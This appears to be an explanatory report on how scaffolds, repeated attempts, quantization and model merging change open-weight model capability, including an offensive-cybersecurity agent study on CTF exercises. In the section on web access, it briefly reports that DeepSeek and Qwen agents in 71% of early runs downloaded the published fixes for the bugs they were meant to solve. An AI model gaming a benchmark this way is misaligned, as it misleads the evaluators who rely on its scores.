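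Repeated attempts need a fresh start each time. A puzzle in a file can be copied and tried again, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls environments that change with each attempt "stateful" and argues that testers should assess them separately, because an attacker may get only one try.

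### Eight GPU-hours on hacking exercises

Wei and colleagues studied how far an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the parent model, with a scaffold that other researchers had built for hacking competitions. The tests came mainly from InterCode CTF, a set of exercises from a competition for high school students. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden string of text. After removing 10 broken exercises, the researchers used 54 for development and 36 for the final score. The baseline agent made a single attempt of up to 20 turns and succeeded 58% of the time on average.

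They tried five kinds of change:

- more attempts;
- more turns per attempt;
- a prompt that the model itself revised after each failure;
- fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts;
- a new workflow for the scaffold, also written by the model.

The best result on a budget of 8 H100-hours, which cost less than $36, was more than 40% above the baseline. A relative gain of 40% raises the success rate from 58% to about 81%, or from 21 to roughly 29 of the 36 exercises. Prompt revision helped most, but more attempts or more turns also brought large gains. The budget allowed up to 33 plain attempts at each exercise, or 15 with revised prompts. Repeated attempts and prompt revision work only where the attacker can start again.

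Fine-tuning and workflow changes also helped, but they used up most of the budget before the test began. The researchers fine-tuned the model on just 33 successful attempts. Five passes over this data improved its results on new exercises, but after ten passes its attempts became more alike, so repeated attempts were less useful.

If every exercise had offered the same 58% chance, as the simple formula assumes, five attempts would have solved 99% of them. The actual gain was much smaller because the model had little chance on some exercises however often it tried.

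The 40% figure is a fair estimate of what a small budget can achieve on easy exercises with perfect feedback, but applying it elsewhere would be risky. The whole gain is about eight exercises. The researchers also picked the best setting for each kind of change by its score on the test exercises, which probably inflates the result a little. But they ruled out web search, human advice and stronger models, all of which a real attacker could use.

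### METR's comparison of scaffolds

In February 2026 METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. It measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing many random resamples of the results and recomputing both horizons for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the resamples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it was worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

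METR looked for errors that could have lowered the commercial scaffolds' results. It fixed some scoring mistakes and gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, which barely changed the horizon. It concedes that its versions of both scaffolds were still somewhat rough. Both products are also meant for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, even though no user was present to reply.

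METR's own scaffolds had a small advantage. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did the reverse, so each commercial scaffold was compared with the METR scaffold that probably suited the model better. However, a later study by another researcher, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), got a similar result. It ran newer models on 80 private programming tasks, in their makers' scaffolds and in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 did 1.25 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better in OpenAI's, both well within the margin of error.

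### Why the results differ

Wei and colleagues compared one attempt with many, while METR gave each model the same token budget in two competent scaffolds, so both findings could be true of the same model. Opus 4.5, for example, might gain nothing from switching to Claude Code but still solve many more hacking exercises with 15 tries at each.

The quality of the baseline explains part of the disagreement. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post from the team that runs the benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. METR had used the same model and found no difference, so the 36-point gap probably reflects a weakness in the standard scaffold. The team suspects that its detailed instructions, which had suited weaker models,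 hindered a stronger one. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the team's scaffold than in Claude Code. Evaluators may therefore underestimate a new model if they test it in a scaffold designed for older ones.

A way to check results matters at least as much. In a hacking exercise, finding the hidden string confirms success at once, so extra attempts directly raise the score. METR's raters can only estimate which action is best, and they use the same model that proposed it. A test suite in ordinary software work is closer to the hidden string, although code can pass the tests and still be wrong.

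The evidence is mixed on whether weak models gain more from scaffolds than strong ones. Hu and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of bug fixes in real projects, the weakest Qwen model scored 6.0 points higher with OpenCode, a full-featured open-source scaffold, than with mini-SWE-agent, while the strongest scored 2.7 points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 0.6 points. On ProgramBench the pattern reversed, and only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode.

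*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) also found no simple trend when it tested three scaffolds on five closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA's general office-type questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop; a team with planner, actor and rater roles; and a design in which the model writes a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the team. The team also helped the two smaller Claude models but had no clear effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

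The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a fault in Anthropic's software affected, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct loop also had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Opus gained about as much from the plan-first design, which used the same search tool as the team of roles. The tools are therefore a likely cause, though either form of planning could also have helped.

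### Tuning to the test

A developer who keeps adjusting a scaffold until its score on a benchmark rises may have improved only that score. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with methods in which an AI system rewrites the scaffold. The methods developed scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, and the paper then measured them on DeepSWE, a different benchmark of 113 tasks. An earlier method, Meta-Harness, gained 2.0 points on the development tasks and lost 4.1 on DeepSWE.

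They also explain why strong models are hard to improve. If a model solves a share *p* of tasks, and a new scaffold rescues a fraction *r* of the failures but spoils a fraction *q* of the successes, the score changes by

(1 − p)·r − p·q

In their best DeepSWE result, a new scaffold raised the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 73.2% to 76.4%. With the scaffold, the model solved about 49% of the tasks it had previously failed and failed about 13% of those it had previously solved. At the same two rates, a model that started at 50% would gain about 18 points, and one that started at 90% would lose about 7. The rates would not stay the same in practice, but the calculation shows why a scaffold that helps a weak model can harm a strong one.

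The 3.2-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to +8.8, so it could be due to chance. Xia and colleagues found gains in all twelve combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark that they tried, which is better evidence than any single result. But they built a separate scaffold for each combination, so their experiment tests whether a scaffold's gains carry over to new tasks, not whether they carry over to new models.

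Web access can inflate a score too. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models in 71% of attempts downloaded the published solution to the bug they were supposed to fix. The researchers threw out those runs and cut off network access. Comparing an agent with and without a web tool, without checking for downloaded solutions, would have shown a very large gain.

### Open-weight models in different scaffolds

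Liu and Han's main experiment is the closest counterpart to METR's for open-weight models. They ran seven models, most of them open-weight, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

No scaffold consistently performed best. On 45 hard bug fixes, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points, even allowing for error.

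Two models were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the gap was under 2 points on the larger set.

Xia and colleagues' baseline scores also allow a comparison between a minimal scaffold and the one each model's developer offers. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

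| Open-weight model | DeepSWE, minimal | DeepSWE, developer's | Terminal-Bench 2.1, minimal | Terminal-Bench 2.1, developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.5 | 55.8 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 63.4 | 60.2 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 89.9 |

All three models scored higher with the minimal scaffold on DeepSWE and with the developer's scaffold on Terminal-Bench. The better scaffold depends on the task, so a user who tests both will usually gain a few points over one who picks without testing.

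A poorly matched scaffold makes a much larger difference. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) ran open-weight models on electrical engineering problems in OpenCode and in Aider, a code-editing scaffold not meant for writing answers. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in OpenCode and 0.44 in Aider, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.93 and 0.85. For most of these models, then, replacing a competent public scaffold with another competent one adds little, and the large gains come from replacing an unsuitable one.

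Scaffolds differ more in cost than in score. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but under 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between OpenCode and Goose, another open-source scaffold, with pass rates at most 8 points apart. The 40-fold figure is hard to believe because, by the paper's numbers, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus. That is too few to resend a conversation each time, so Goose's counter probably misses most of the repeated input.

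### Models trained with their scaffolds

Cursor trained Composer 2 with RL inside its own scaffold, and METR notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have also optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models. If a model learns to work in one scaffold, an outsider's scaffold may no longer suit it. The CORE-Bench team worries that this gives model developers a lasting advantage over independent scaffold builders.

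The effect is easiest to measure in small open-weight derivatives. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (*DCAS*, 2026) ran four of them and their parents on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Most public training data for coding agents comes from one scaffold, OpenHands. The table shows how many points each derivative gained over its parent in each scaffold, calculated from their scores.

| Derivative | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
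|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |

The derivatives beat their parents in all but one case, so some of the gain from fine-tuning remained when the scaffold changed, though it could shrink from more than 20 points to 6 or 8. The one loss occurred because OpenCode could not read SWE-Lego's tool-call format. The OpenHands scores for the derivatives come from earlier reports, which may make that column look a little better than the others.

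*CoTrace* (2026) describes the same problem in a project that developed a model and its scaffold together. In the minimal scaffold, the parent model fixed 34.7% of bugs and the fine-tuned version only 24.7%. The fine-tuned version fixed 35.0% in the scaffold developed with it, so nearly all of its apparent improvement from 24.7% came from matching the model to the scaffold. A gain credited to fine-tuning and one credited to a scaffold may therefore be the same gain, which an estimator should count only once.

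Scaffolds can also become obsolete as the model changes. *JoMoHa* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A model that had received further training finished one task in 14 turns without its old scaffold. With the scaffold, it reached the 50-turn limit because the scaffold failed to record that an object was already clean. In *Training with Harnesses* (2026), researchers trained a model to reproduce a scaffold's benefit without using the scaffold. Adding the scaffold back sometimes made the answers worse.

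### Whether a public scaffold transfers

Some scaffolds work across models. Lewis applied the memory changes, without adjusting them, to three more models of different designs, and all three fixed more bugs. *HarnessNet* (2026) describes a scaffold that researchers developed with Qwen3.5-9B for ALFWorld and then used with a Gemma model from Google. Gemma improved about as much as Qwen had. Both models had failed most of the tasks without the scaffold, so they had a lot of room to improve.

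In both cases the scaffold supplied something the models lacked, such as a way to stay within a small context window or to keep track of the state of a game. Such features probably transfer well to other models. Conventions, such as the format of a tool request or when an agent should stop exploring, transfer badly to a model that has learned different ones. Thangarajah and colleagues found that training can make a model less dependent on a particular scaffold. After they fine-tuned a model on 576 successful attempts that included written plans, all from Claude Code, it also improved in scaffolds it had not seen in training.

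Developers of open-weight models often publish their own scaffolds too, as Alibaba and DeepSeek do, so the developer's scaffold belongs in the release-day baseline alongside a minimal loop. Beyond that baseline, outsiders can often add only a few points on ordinary programming tasks, but more on new kinds of work for which nobody has yet built a suitable scaffold. Repeated attempts can add much more wherever a reliable checker exists, but the user pays for every attempt.

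## Quantization and the hardware a model needs

Scaffolds and repeated attempts only help people who can run the model in the first place. Quantization makes that possible on cheaper machines.

### Scale, round, store

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes the formats of llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run models at home. The program divides the weights into small blocks, typically of 32, and gives each block a scale *s*. For each weight *w* it stores a whole number *q*, from which it later restores an approximate weight *w′*:

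q = round(w/s)  and  w′ = s · q

With 4 bits, the stored integer *q* can run from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.70, a scale of 0.1 works. The program stores 0.70, 0.32 and 0.04 as 7, 3 and 0, and reads them back as 0.70, 0.30 and 0. An outlier of 7.0 in the same block would push the scale up to 1 and turn both 0.32 and 0.04 into 0. Small blocks do better than large ones because an outlier affects fewer weights. Each block also has to store its scale, so a "4-bit" file with a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights uses 4.5 bits per weight.

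The average squared rounding error is about *s*²/12, where *s* is the step between neighbouring values. Each bit removed doubles the step and so quadruples the squared error. Going from 8 bits to 7 does little harm because the error starts out tiny, but going from 3 to 2 can ruin a model.

Post-training methods quantize a finished model and correct the worst rounding errors. They run sample text through the model to see which weights matter. GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it hasn't reached yet to offset the error so far. AWQ finds the weights that get multiplied by large numbers and rescales them so that rounding distorts them less.

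Mixed precision gives sensitive layers more bits. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) estimates how much damage each part of the model would suffer at each bit width, then picks the combination of bit widths with the least total damage within a size limit. It measures damage only on the tokens the model itself writes during coding sessions, because long tool outputs would otherwise dominate the estimate.

The third option is to round the weights during training. The model computes its answers with rounded weights, while the training algorithm updates a higher-precision copy, which is then rounded again. NVIDIA did this for the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), training a 2-bit version to match the output probabilities of its 16-bit parent over 26 billion tokens. Post-training quantization needs much less computing, so it suits outsiders better.

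### Memory for a trillion weights

A model with *N* weights at *b* bits each needs *N* × *b*/8 bytes. For Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights, that gives:

- 2.08 TB at 16 bits
- 0.52 TB at 4 bits
- 0.21 TB at 1.58 bits

The last figure is for weights that can only be −1, 0 or +1, which take about 1.58 bits each (log₂ 3). Real files are larger. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* describes a three-value format with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, which comes to 1.71 bits per weight. Current software stores each value in a 2-bit slot, which raises the total to about 2.13 bits per weight, or 0.28 TB for K2.5.

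Moonshot AI released K2.5 with most of its weights already stored at low precision. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed models, puts the released model at about 600 GB. Unsloth's smallest file takes 240 GB, or 1.85 bits per weight, so outside developers cut the memory by 60%. Measuring from the 16-bit size of 2.08 TB would overstate the cut at 88%. K2.5's successor, K2.6, is similar, with a lossless file only 10 GB larger than the 4-bit one.

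Running a model takes more memory than its weights occupy. The program also keeps a cache of results for every token of the conversation, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In PrismML's measurements of a model with 27 billion weights, the total at 16 bits grew from 52.6 GB with 4,000 tokens of context to 59.3 GB with 100,000. The three-value version grew from 8.4 GB to 14.7 GB, almost the same increase. Storing the cache at 4 bits reduced the 14.7 GB to about 10.1 GB. Agents fill long contexts, so someone who checks only the file size may find that the model loads and then runs out of memory partway through a task.

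### Speed and slower memory

To write one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory. For a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, as Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, explain. The top speed is then

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

PrismML's three-value file is 7.2 GB and runs at 26 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Pro laptop, which implies the laptop reads about 190 GB a second. A file twice the size would run at about half the speed, so quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller.

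Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them easier to run at home. K2.5 uses roughly 32 billion weights per token, which take up 7.4 GB at 1.85 bits each, so the experts can sit in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper than a graphics card's. A desktop's memory supplies roughly 80 GB a second, for which the formula gives 11 tokens a second. Unsloth reports about 10 with one 24 GB graphics card and 256 GB of ordinary memory. If part of the model has to be read from a disk, the speed can drop below 2.

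Ten tokens a second is fine for a chat but slow for an agent. Kim reports that a task in the DeepSWE benchmark takes about 150 tool calls on average, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. At ten tokens a second, an agent would need 83 minutes just to write 50,000 tokens.

The table applies these sums to machines in late 2026. The GPU counts in the H200 rows are the file size divided by the 141 GB of memory on each of these data-center GPUs, which leaves little room for context.

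| Model | Weights in memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 27B, 1.125 bits | 3.9 GB | iPhone 17 Pro |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | gaming card, 24 GB for long contexts |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, 74 billion weights, mostly 2 bits | 22 GB | 24 GB of fast memory |
| Kimi K2.5, 1.85 bits | 240 GB | desktop with a 24 GB card and 256 GB of ordinary memory |
| Kimi K3, 1.7 bits | 594 GB | NVIDIA DGX Station, or a Mac Studio linked to a 128 GB device |
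| Kimi K2.5, as released | about 600–630 GB | five H200s |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1.56 TB | twelve H200s |

The Kimi K3 figures come from Unsloth's *Kimi K3*. Unsloth says K2.5 as released needs at least four H200s, but four hold only 564 GB, so part of the model would have to sit in slower memory.

### Measured losses

In most tests, quantizing a model to 4 bits lowers its score by a few points at most, and larger losses start below 3 bits. The scores in this table are percentages, and the bit widths are true averages where the publisher gives them.

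| Bits per weight | Model | Test | 16-bit score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 (sold as 4) | Qwen3.6-27B | mean of 15 benchmarks | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| 4 | Llama-3.1-70B | questions about Finnish health records | 95.3 | 92.1 |
| 4 | a 9-billion-weight model | data-engineering tasks | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| 3.4 to 3.6 | Llama-3.1-8B | mean of 5 benchmarks | 69.5 | 65.5 to 68.8 |
| 2.8 (sold as 2) | Qwen3.6-27B | mean of 15 benchmarks | 85.1 | 72.7 |
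| 1.71, trained | Qwen3.6-27B | mean of 15 benchmarks | 85.1 | 80.5 |
| 1.125, trained | Qwen3.6-27B | mean of 15 benchmarks | 85.1 | 76.1 |

The quantization method can matter more than the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B fell to 65.1% at 8 bits, far below its score at 4 bits, and a related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. Eight bits can represent the weights more finely than four, so the method or the software probably caused these drops. Unsloth reports a similar case with Kimi K3, where another group's file was larger than Unsloth's smallest one but predicted text far worse.

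### Long agent tasks

An agent acts on its own earlier output, so a small error might grow. Suppose compression adds a 0.3% chance per tool call of a mistake that the agent can't undo, a difference too small to notice on a single question. Over 150 calls, about 64% (0.997^150) of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded would still succeed.

Kim collected results for compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B on two agent benchmarks. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the 16-bit model's score in the same set-up.

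| File | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90 | 94 |
| Unsloth | 3.47 | 85 | 101 |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63 | 87 |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54 | 75 |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107 | 102 |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105 | 96 |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75 | 84 |

The 3-bit GSQ-RCO file scored 96.9% on AIME's maths problems, against 97.7% for the 16-bit model, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. NariQ's files at 3.0 and 2.5 bits did about as well as the 16-bit model on both kinds of test. NariQ solved 47 tasks and the 16-bit model solved 44, a difference within the noise.

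Kim's comparison slightly favors NariQ. Kim ran the NariQ files in Claude Code with one attempt per task, while the other figures come from Unsloth's tests, which used a minimal scaffold and at least three attempts. Kim also developed the method for coding agents, though the calibration data excluded every project that appears in DeepSWE. Showing that 2.5 bits is generally enough would require tests on other models.

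Other studies suggest that rounding errors do not always accumulate. *Mix-Quant* (2026) distinguishes between reading a prompt and writing a response. Rounding makes the model's reading less precise but leaves the prompt itself unchanged, whereas a wrong token in the response can change everything the model writes after it. *STEPQuant* (2026) studied the running state that some layers of Qwen3.8-27B update with every token. The effect of a single error injected into that state fell to under 5% of its initial size within about a thousand tokens. Crude 6-bit rounding at every step made predictions steadily worse over 64,000 tokens, but a more careful method reduced that drift about 300-fold.

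A benchmark score can also miss damage from quantization. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service requests. Gemma-4-31B tried to use tools it didn't have 649 times at 16 bits and 1,646 times at 4 bits, yet its score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered. When the researchers counted only successes with two failed calls or fewer, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

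Nearly all the extra failures were kinds of mistakes that the 16-bit model already made, and they didn't become relatively more common as the conversation went on. Qwen3.6-27B, which rarely made such mistakes, was unaffected. Reminding the compressed Gemma model of its real tools after each failure cut the bad calls to 82 and raised its score to 71.3%. An agent loses time on a mistake it can undo, but it may fail the whole task if the mistake deletes a file or locks an account.

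Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits in coding agents that could run their programs. The share of problems their largest model solved still fell from 13.9% to about 11%, and with so few problems solved, the test could easily miss a real loss.

### The 27-billion-weight model at 1.125 bits

PrismML made Bonsai 27B, a one-bit model with 27 billion weights, from Qwen3.6-27B. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a Hugging Face release report published in July, stated that Bonsai kept about 90% of its full-precision score. Each weight is either −1 or +1, and a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight.

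The arithmetic holds up. 27.3 billion weights at 1.125 bits take 3.8 GB, and 76.11 divided by 85.07 is 89.5%. But a retained share makes losses look small. The error rate rose from about 15% to 24%, which is 60% more wrong answers. The average also hides big differences between skills. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* gives these scores:

| Skill | 16 bits | 1.125 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95.3 | 91.7 |
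| Coding | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 65.8 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 59.6 |

The announcement describes tool calling as within a few points of full precision, which doesn't fit a 14-point drop.

Galanti and colleagues, at Apple and Texas A&M, independently tested the one-bit model on four sets of programming problems. It scored 85.5% on the easiest set, against 89.3% for the 16-bit model, and 19.2% against 26.7% on BigCodeBench. Its four scores add up to 90% of the 16-bit model's total, ranging from 72% to 96% on individual sets. On one benchmark that PrismML also used, their 16-bit model scored 16.8% and PrismML's scored 87.8%, so the set-ups must have differed a lot, perhaps in how long the model could reason.

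The one-bit model was less reliable than its parent, but given 50 attempts per problem, it solved nearly the same share at least once as its parent did. Two to four attempts, checked against visible tests, were enough to match the parent's single attempt. Parallel attempts can take little extra time because they share one reading of the weights, but this depends on the machine. Four one-bit attempts took longer than one 16-bit attempt on an M3 Max laptop, but less time on an M5 Pro.

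The 90% claim is therefore right as an average over short tasks, but it is probably too generous for agents. PrismML says that long coding jobs are not yet a strong point even of its three-value version, which scores higher. Bonsai is also little evidence of what ordinary users can do to a model themselves, because PrismML (2026) trained it on Google's TPU chips. Users can download the result for free.

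### Signs of an overstated result

Easy benchmarks are the most common problem in tests of quantized models. The 2.8-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, compared with 93.4 for the 16-bit model. On the 2026 AIME, a math competition, it scored 57.5, compared with 93.3. Someone who tried only a few general questions could have missed the much larger drop in math.

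Tests with short answers miss the same damage because a model that writes 200 tokens has few chances to go wrong. A claim about agents needs a test of at least a hundred steps, which ideally reports the number of failed steps as well as the final score.

A missing comparison between compressed and full-precision models is harder to notice on a page full of numbers. Unsloth's K2.5 guide includes a long benchmark table, but the scores are for the original model, not the compressed files the guide explains how to run. In a post about Kimi K3, Unsloth compared its one-bit file with the original and two closed models on a single prompt, which asked for an animation of a bursting aquarium. The company said it was not claiming to beat the other models, and one prompt could not have supported that claim.

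Unsloth publishes a more useful figure for K3, the share of positions where the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. The match rate is 78.9% for the smallest file and 90.4% for an 861 GB file. For comparison, Akgül and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a model's most likely token at only 1% to 4% of positions. Many of K3's changed tokens are probably harmless synonyms, but the smallest file differs at about one position in five, so it needs its own benchmark scores.

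### A larger model in the same memory

The best reason to quantize is to run a larger model than would otherwise fit. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) puts this as a formula. Suppose a weight stored with *P* bits is worth a fraction *f*(*P*) of a full-precision weight. A memory budget of *M* bits holds *M*/*P* weights, so their total worth is

M · f(P)/P

The best precision is the one with the highest *f*(*P*)/*P*. In the paper's experiments, this was the lowest stable precision, with the saved memory used for more weights.

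*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compares two models. One has 4 billion weights and takes 8 GB at 16 bits. The other has 9 billion weights but takes only about 6.5 GB at 4 bits, and it was more accurate and faster.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt takes the idea further. The table compares its 2-bit version with its 16-bit version and with a smaller competing model at 16 bits.

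| Test | Bolt, mostly 2 bits (22 GB) | Bolt, 16 bits (148 GB) | Qwen3.6-35B, 16 bits (about 70 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 44.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 66.8 | 70.0 | 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 83.4 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 16.9 | 21.8 | 19.5 |

The compressed model lost some ability, but on three of the four tests it still beat a rival that takes up three times as much memory. It did worse on factual recall. NVIDIA ran these tests itself. The two models also differ in training, so bit width explains only part of the result.

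Quantization raises the public capability floor only for people without enough memory to run the original model, since no compressed file here reliably beat the model it was made from. On a card with room for about 10 GB of weights, the best earlier version of Qwen3.8-27B in Kim's table of published results solved 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the 16-bit original, which takes up 55.6 GB. With NariQ's files, the same card can run a version that solves about as many as the original.

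## Merging models that share a parent

A merged model is the same size as each of the models it combines and needs no further training. Someone might merge a derivative that is good at maths with another that is good at code, hoping for a model that is good at both. MergeKit, a free program, merges the models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, puts the number of merged models in public repositories in the thousands.

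### Why a shared parent matters

A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Imagine the loss as the height of a landscape in which every possible set of weights is a point. Pre-training brings a model down into a wide valley, and fine-tuning usually moves it only a short way along the valley floor. Two derivatives of one parent therefore tend to lie in the same valley, and so does the point halfway between them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a limit on the damage from averaging two such models:

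loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (K/8) · D²

Here *D* is the distance between the two sets of weights and *K* is the steepest curvature of the landscape. Halving the distance cuts the limit to a quarter. The limit assumes both models have nearly finished training.

Unrelated models usually have very different weights, even when they are similarly capable. This is because the units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer with just 10 units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. If unit 5 responds to French in one model and to Python in another, averaging the models' weights produces a unit that does neither job well. Fine-tuning keeps the parent's ordering, so unit 5 does roughly the same job in every model derived from that parent.

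There are partial exceptions to the need for a shared parent. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) cut models of different sizes down to common dimensions before averaging them. Merging raised a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 64.3% to 72.6% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while random noise of similar size raised it only to 65.7%. On GSM8K, the merged model beat the noisy one by just 2 points.

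Sharing a parent doesn't guarantee a good merge either. Merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat, both derived from Llama 2, produces a much worse model. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate how differences in vocabulary or design can make related models incompatible. Gilestro merged 39 pairs of specialist models and found that most of the damage came from pairs with contradictory habits, such as one model answering "yes/no" and the other "1/2" to the same kind of question. Asking both models the same questions beforehand helped predict the damage, but measuring the distance between their weights did not.

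### Adding differences to the parent

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the formula behind most merging. Subtracting the parent's weights *W₀* from a derivative's weights *Wᵢ* gives a "task vector", which records what fine-tuning changed. The merged model is

W = W₀ + λ · Σ αᵢ (Wᵢ − W₀)

where αᵢ sets the share of each derivative and λ scales the total change. The table applies this to three invented weights.

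| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Maths model | 0.56 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Coding model | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Plain average of the two models | 0.53 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| Parent plus both differences in full | 0.56 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

*THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and Thai, points out that averaging the models is the same as taking the parent and adding the average of their differences from it. Averaging the two specialists therefore halves each one's changes, and averaging ten would leave a tenth. Adding the differences in full avoids this on weights 1 and 2, each of which only one specialist changed. The specialists changed weight 3 in opposite directions, so the sum matches neither one's trained value.

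The main recipes deal with these two problems in different ways:

- **Task arithmetic** tunes λ on test problems to offset the dilution. A larger λ also moves the model further from its parent, and He and colleagues found that this made it forget more general knowledge.
- **SLERP** moves along an arc between two models instead of a straight line. The straight-line midpoint of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either, and the arc keeps the full length.
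- **TIES** discards the smallest changes, then checks whether the positive or the negative changes to each weight are larger in total, and drops those on the losing side. On weight 3 it would drop the maths model's +0.03 and keep the coding model's −0.05.
- **DARE** deletes a random fraction of each model's changes and scales up the rest, so that fewer of them collide.
- **Model Stock** averages the derivatives and then moves the result back towards the parent. The more the derivatives disagree, the further it moves.

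A program can also search for the mixing weights. An evolutionary search tries many mixes, scores them on validation problems and makes new mixes from the best ones. The scores can be very noisy. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) describes a run on Terminal-Bench in which mixing two models at 0.25 and 0.75 solved 12 of 50 validation tasks, while 0.30 and 0.70 solved 5. The mixes differ so little that chance probably explains much of the gap, but the run kept the one that scored 12. A search over hundreds of mixes would be more likely to pick a mix that scored well by luck.

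### What merging costs

A weighted average of two models takes three operations per weight, two multiplications and an addition. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pre-training takes 10^13 to 10^15 operations per weight. Merging two models with 671 billion weights each takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, which one H100 can do in less than a second, so reading and writing the files takes far longer than the arithmetic. This is too little compute for any rule based on training compute to detect.

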